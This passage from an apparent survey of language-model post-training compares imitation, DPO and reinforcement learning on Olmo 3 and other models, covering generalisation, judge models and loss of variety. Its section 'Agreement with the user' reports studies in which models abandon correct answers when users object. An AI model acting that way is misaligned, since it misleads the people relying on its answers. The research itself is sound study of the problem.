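People have to write the rules, but nobody rates the answers. The next table shows what this stage added to the versions of Olmo 3 that answer directly. IFBench resembles IFEval but uses kinds of constraints that the training did not include.

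| Model | Test | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 7B | AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| 32B | IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| 32B | AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The gains on IFBench suggest that training a model on some constraints helps it follow others. But AlpacaEval scores, which measure open-ended quality, fell by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 9.9 for the larger. This stage also included mathematics, programming and conversation, so the constraints may not account for the whole drop. Still, when the team trained a reasoning model on constraints alone, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Adding other prompts, including conversations scored by a judge model, kept both scores high.

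A rubric extends scoring to requests that no program can check. It lists the qualities of a good answer, and a judge model scores the answer on each one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a short, general rubric in which the judge rates truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness from 1 to 5. These scores determine which answer in a pair is preferred. A checklist is more specific, with yes-or-no questions written for one request. For a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the questions might be whether the answer mentions that people walked on the Moon, whether a six-year-old would know all the words, and whether everything in it is true. The reward could be the share of questions answered with yes. Whoever writes the questions decides what counts as good, and the judge has to know the history to tell whether the answer is true.

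The judge can be a small model. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on about 19,000 existing ratings of answers to compare a new answer with a reference answer and output a score between 0 and 1. They used the score as the reward for training small Qwen 2.5 models that were already instruction-tuned. GPT-4 rated the resulting three-billion-parameter model above Qwen's own seven-billion-parameter model but below its 32-billion-parameter one.

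Rewards based on similarity to the reference answer, measured by either shared words or embeddings, made the models worse than before training. In the RLSR experiments, by contrast, a reward based on embeddings usually beat imitation. But RLSR started from base models, which had more to learn, and its embedding models compared whole answers.

In one example from Liang and colleagues, the prompt asks for 66 words about a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. A larger reward model trained on general preference data scored a 688-word answer 0.37 and a 58-word answer 0.22. The new judge scored them 0.45 and 0.82, in the same order as the human ratings of 1 and 4 out of 5. A reward model trained on preferences can therefore give a higher score to an answer that violates an instruction, even one that a program could check by counting words.

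### Reinforcement learning on a base model

Ai2 also applied reinforcement learning directly to Olmo 3's base model, with no imitation or DPO first. Separate runs rewarded the model for mathematics, programming or obeying constraints, and another run combined all three with general conversation. The model improved on the rewarded tasks, but the combined run improved it less in each area than a run devoted to that area. The team also repeated the training with random rewards to check that the base model had not already seen the test questions, and test scores did not rise.

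Little of this improvement carried over to creative writing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare stories by different versions of Olmo 3. The versions trained with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning beat the base model more than 97% of the time. Those trained with reinforcement learning alone did no better than the base model, winning about 50% of the time. They scored about 49% on IFEval, compared with 79% for the fully trained reasoning version.

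Karouzos and colleagues point out that none of the rewards was for creative writing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero did better on open-ended requests after similar training, but its base model was nearly a hundred times as large. The Olmo 3 comparison also can't show whether demonstrations or preferences made the other versions' stories better, because those versions had trained on both.

### Where people still decide

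Some developers now give models much the same instructions as human annotators. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, the language models that labelled pairs were given the annotators' guideline almost word for word. Each prompt also contained up to eight pairs from a carefully checked reference set, with notes on what to look for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a judge model to save money and make large experiments possible, and says it does not aim to replace human judgement entirely.

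Human feedback helped to determine the length of Olmo 3's answers, although its delta-learning pairs needed no ratings. Ai2's staff helped to choose the final models by trying them out, in what *Olmo 3* calls "vibe tests". At the DPO stage, they almost always preferred a version with shorter answers, even though it scored lower in mathematics. The team chose the shorter style, and after reinforcement learning that model also had the better test scores.

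## Unfamiliar requests and side effects

Olmo 3's average test scores did not show that Ai2's staff would prefer shorter answers. Such averages can also hide other problems. A win rate depends on the prompts in the test, so a model may do well on requests like those in its training data and badly on others. A judge usually sees one answer per prompt, so giving everybody the same explanation of the moon landing does not lower a model's score. Few tests check whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user objects.

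### New prompts, new tasks and new formats

A model generalises if it still answers well when requests differ from those it trained on. Suppose a model is trained to explain historical events to children. A request to explain the first ascent of Everest is only a new prompt, while a request to plan a school trip to a space museum is a new type of task. A request to set out the moon landing as a table, with a row for each day, needs a new answer format. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar requests minus the score on unfamiliar ones. A small gap can be misleading, because a model that does equally badly on both has no gap.

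*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared imitation alone with imitation followed by RLHF, both on LLaMA 7B. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the imitation-trained model. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer.

For open-ended instructions, the researchers used AlpacaFarm's models and three sets of test prompts. They generated the first and most familiar set in the same way as the training data. The second, AlpacaEval, was more varied. The third, a new set called Sequential Instructions, contained requests with several steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

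RLHF beat imitation on all three sets. On AlpacaEval the two had similar generalisation gaps, although RLHF's win rate against imitation was about 3.5 points higher there than on the familiar prompts. On Sequential Instructions, the hardest set, RLHF's gap was clearly smaller. That would help explain why RLHF models do so well with real users, whose requests are often unlike the training data.

The result has other possible explanations, though. AlpacaFarm's RLHF model wrote much longer answers than the imitation-trained one. Longer answers help with requests that have several parts, and GPT-4 tends to rate them higher. The RLHF model was also trained on more instructions.

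RLHF had no such advantage in summarisation. Kirk and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and performance fell by about the same amount for all the methods. A small check with human raters casts some doubt on GPT-4's judgments. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the imitation-trained model's 8% of the time, while the human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

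*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* studies the same shift from Reddit to news with newer models and more methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning much like the one Ai2 used for Olmo 3. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by a small GPT-5 model.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
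|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit preferences | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| The same, then PPO on Reddit preferences | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Imitation of Reddit and news summaries | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| Imitation of a larger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |

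Preferences about Reddit summaries carried over to news articles. All three kinds of preference tuning reached nearly the same win rate on news, more than 20 points above imitation of the same Reddit data. They differed mainly in how well they did on Reddit, where PPO made the model worse. This is why DPO seems to generalise worst and PPO best when judged by the gap alone.

Imitation did about as well when its data included human-written news summaries, and far better when a larger model wrote the summaries. DPO on pairs that ranked the larger model's summaries above the human ones reached only 78.5% on news. A judge model may score another model's writing higher than a person's, so the highest scores are probably inflated. Still, a developer who knows what requests to expect can make them familiar to the model by adding demonstrations. A tenth of the larger model's summaries worked as well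 as the full set.

The study's test on advice is closer to what an assistant does, but it shows very little. Llama models trained on Reddit answers to engineering questions won 60% of comparisons on cooking questions after imitation and 61% after DPO, but the untuned model also won 61%. The judge also missed some answers written in the wrong style for cooking. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, for example, a DPO-trained model wrote mostly about fat running off the pan, smoke and oven fires. When the researchers told the judge to mark down such answers, both tuned models lost three to four points.

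### Whether imitation only memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) makes a stronger claim against imitation. It trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or the visual surroundings. Models trained by reinforcement learning adapted, while models trained only by imitation kept following the old rules. Reinforcement learning still needed some imitation first to stabilize the model's output format.

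Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate correct answers to a card game in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. In training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10, so a correct answer for two kings, a four and an ace was 10 + 10 + 4 × 1. The model succeeded 71% of the time under this rule. When the prompt changed the value of face cards to 5, a correct answer for the same hand became 4 × 5 + 5 − 1, and the model never succeeded under this new rule.

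The researchers then gave the model the new rule in the prompt but scored its answers by the old one, and it succeeded 68% of the time. So the model could still play the game but was ignoring the rule in the prompt. The rule had been the same in every training example, so the model could lower its loss without using it.

If that explanation is right, varying the rule during training should solve the problem. The researchers tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with random words in each training example and gave the words' meanings in the prompt. In the test, they used letters, numbers or symbols instead.

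| Training of Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban | Usual names for the moves | New names | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Imitation of moves, with varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Imitation of reasoning and moves, with varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Brief imitation, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Training on varied names taught the model to follow new ones but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required demonstrations that included the reasoning behind each move. With both changes, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test and nearly every card-game test. However, Llama solved 37% of the five-card problems after reinforcement learning, against 23% after imitation.

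The experiment shows that imitation can do more than memorise, but it is less convincing as a comparison with reinforcement learning. The researchers took the reasoning in the demonstrations from Qwen3-8B models that they had first trained on each game by reinforcement learning, and they kept only correct solutions, so imitation passed on what reinforcement learning had discovered. The reinforcement learning baseline was also weak. On ordinary Sokoban puzzles, Llama succeeded 43% of the time after reinforcement learning and 92% after imitation.

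*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also links the same gap to the training data, in models that process images as well as text, and proposes filtering the demonstrations to narrow it.

Some direct evidence suggests that preference tuning handles new answer formats better than imitation does. *Metis-SPECS* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for reasoning about images on one format and tested it on another. The model learned the training format fastest with imitation but then did poorly on the new one. With DPO, it learned more slowly but did better on the new format. Adding an imitation loss to DPO worked best overall. The methods used equal numbers of examples, but each DPO example contains two answers, so DPO also used more training text.

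All these tasks have checkable answers, and only the *Metis-SPECS* experiments involve preference data. Lin, Sang and colleagues acknowledge not testing open-ended or creative writing. Their explanation could well apply there, since Tk-Instruct also did badly when test prompts were formatted differently from its training prompts. But the main direct evidence that preference tuning generalises better to open-ended requests is the Sequential Instructions result, and length and extra training prompts may have contributed to that result.

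### Loss of variety

A model can give a good answer to every request and still give nearly the same answer each time. To measure this, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. Counting distinct words and phrases captures variety of wording. For variety of meaning, they take the embedding vectors $E(y_i)$ of the $K$ answers, and diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs:

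$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E(y_i),E(y_j)\big)$$

Sixteen rocket stories about the moon landing would score low even if each used different words. The Vendi score expresses the same similarities as an effective number of different answers:

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by $K$. If eight of the sixteen answers were the same story and the other eight were the same unrelated timetable, the score would be 2. Another measure uses a classifier to check whether sentences from different answers contradict one another.

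Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries from RLHF were much less varied in wording and meaning than those from imitation, but they contradicted one another about as often. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Using a reward model to pick the best of 16 samples did not, so such selection alone can't explain the effect. In initial tests on open-ended instructions, the researchers found no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

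When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, which is supposed to keep answers varied, both quality and variety fell.

Imitation isn't necessarily safer than preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues followed 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B through training, sampling 16 answers to each prompt from 15 sets of tasks. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored.

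| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons at length before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million answers from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The direct version imitated a broader mixture of sources and lost less at that stage, but DPO then removed more. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO did little to the reasoning version because so little variety was left to remove. The same method can therefore have very different effects depending on the data and the earlier training.

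It is harder to say how much of the loss the data caused. The direct version started from the reasoning version's imitation-trained checkpoint. It typically regained about 40% of the variety lost there, and nobody knows how much it would have lost if it had started from the base model. Both versions also ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so the data seems to have affected when the variety disappeared more than how much disappeared.

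The outputs lost diversity in meaning more than in wording. For prompts asking for stories, the measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, but diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score from 6.9 to about 2.6. Readers might not notice, because the stories were usually better individually than the base model's.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On IFEval, about 83% remained. The same calculation cannot be done for stories or contested moral questions. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's variety, which may mean that some reasonable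 views no longer appear.

Whether imitation preserves variety depends largely on whose text the model imitates. A model that imitates a repetitive one becomes repetitive too, even without preference data of its own. In the summarisation experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, diversity of meaning was 0.46 after imitation of human-written Reddit summaries and 0.24 after DPO. When the training summaries came from a larger model, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the methods that train on fixed data, including imitation. Many of the resulting summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses" and then saying what the author argues or recommends. About 10% of them fitted the template exactly, compared with 10.5% of the larger model's summaries and about 0.2% of human-written ones.

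*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that imitation and reward-based tuning affect different things, and that their effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions differ from their effects on the variety of its finished answers.

Researchers have tested a few remedies besides the KL penalty:

- Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers kept more variety than training on fixed data. With a reward model based on the larger teacher's summaries, diversity was 0.22 after PPO and 0.25 after GRPO.
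- Imitating human-written summaries from both Reddit and news gave a diversity of 0.31, with a far lower win rate than the teacher's summaries produced.
- Making Olmo 3's reasoning version answer without reasoning first restored almost no variety and lowered its accuracy.

Karouzos and colleagues recommend using demonstrations from several teachers with different training. That seems sensible given the direct version's partial recovery, but they have not tested it in isolation. Skipping imitation and DPO preserved nearly all the variety but did not improve the quality of the stories.

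### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured one form of it on 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook gave a different answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

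For the direct version of Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after imitation and 32% after DPO, and reinforcement learning left it about the same. Ai2 had built the DPO data from about 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. Blank and colleagues retrained the imitation-trained model on parts of this data:

| Further training of Olmo 3 7B | Sycophancy rate |
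|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the pairs | 32% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | Below about 22% |
| Imitation of the preferred answers | Below about 22% |

Nothing obvious in the data taught the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and a user corrected the model on a fact in just 11 of those. In these cases both answers complied with the user, and the preferred one was simply better. Overall, a judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false assumption, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

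Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the difference between the two teachers. With delta-learning pairs, DPO in effect learns to tell the answers of the preferred teacher, $C$, from those of the rejected one, $R$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ came from $C$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

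This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of $\ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore higher for whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not it makes an answer better. For Olmo 3, $C$ was Qwen3-32B and $R$ was Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so giving in would receive a reward of about $\ln 22.5 \approx 3.1$.

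To test this, the researchers trained 15 student models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other methods that contrast better and worse answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

The formula describes a student that has learned how the teachers differ on every possible text, but the training pairs hardly ever show a user objecting. The student must infer how each teacher would react to an objection from differences in unrelated answers, and it remains unclear how it does so. Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so teachers that differ in sycophancy will often differ in ability and style too.

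Judged pairs probably did less harm because they came from a pool of 23 models, which made an extreme difference in sycophancy between preferred and rejected answers less likely. Results from Tülu 3 support this explanation. Its official DPO stage, which used judged pairs from many models, slightly reduced sycophancy in the eight-billion-parameter version. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models that Ai2 had used, DPO more than doubled sycophancy. Preference tuning therefore doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, but it can amplify unintended differences between preferred and rejected answers.

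Instruction tuning does not avoid sycophancy, since Olmo 3 already gave in 12% of the time before DPO. Training it to imitate the preferred answers raised the rate further, though less than DPO did. A teacher model therefore passes on some of its sycophancy through demonstrations alone. The study doesn't show whether human-written demonstrations would do better.

To find the pairs driving the sycophancy, the researchers looked for those whose two answers differed, in the model's internal activity, in the same direction as the change DPO had caused. Removing the 60,000 closest matches barely affected the sycophancy rate. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the dataset, and about 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect.

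Blank and colleagues instead recommend choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge select from a large pool. Using judged pairs alone could lower average scores, because Ai2 got its best average score by combining them with delta learning. The evidence is also limited to models of seven or eight billion parameters and to short factual answers, whereas somebody asking for advice may press a model in subtler ways.

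### Longer answers

Preference tuning also tends to make answers longer and more heavily formatted. Lambert shows this with two versions of Tülu 3 70B that were asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The instruction-tuned version answers in four plain paragraphs, a little under 300 words. The version also trained with DPO uses more than 500 words and adds a numbered list of five elements, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, with bold headings throughout.

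Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar. The longer one is easier to scan, and some readers would want its examples, but others would have to search it for the definition. This single pair illustrates the tendency but doesn't measure it. Still, the answer got longer even though Ai2 had used a form of DPO designed to control length.

Answers grow longer partly because many people prefer long, complete answers to terse ones, particularly when judging quickly, and a model trained on the average of many judgements learns to write for that average. Length can also come from the source of the preference pairs, as with Olmo 3, whose larger teacher model often wrote much more than the smaller one. The extra words can be useful. Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model, gave longer answers after further preference tuning and rose ten places in Chatbot Arena's ranking. But Lambert credits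 the high Arena scores of Llama 3's instruct models partly to their being more succinct than their rivals, so people's votes don't always favour length.

Models trained by imitation match the length of their demonstrations, and imitation has no built-in tendency to lengthen answers. Alpaca's answers were short, like the text-davinci-003 answers it was trained on. A model trained to imitate a long-winded, preference-tuned chatbot will give long answers, even if its developer collects no preference comparisons.

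Length-corrected win rates reduce the benefit of padding in published results, but they don't shorten a model's answers. Changing the training addresses length more directly. For Olmo 3, Ai2 limited the difference in length between the two answers in each conversational pair and considered its staff's preference for shorter answers when choosing the final model.
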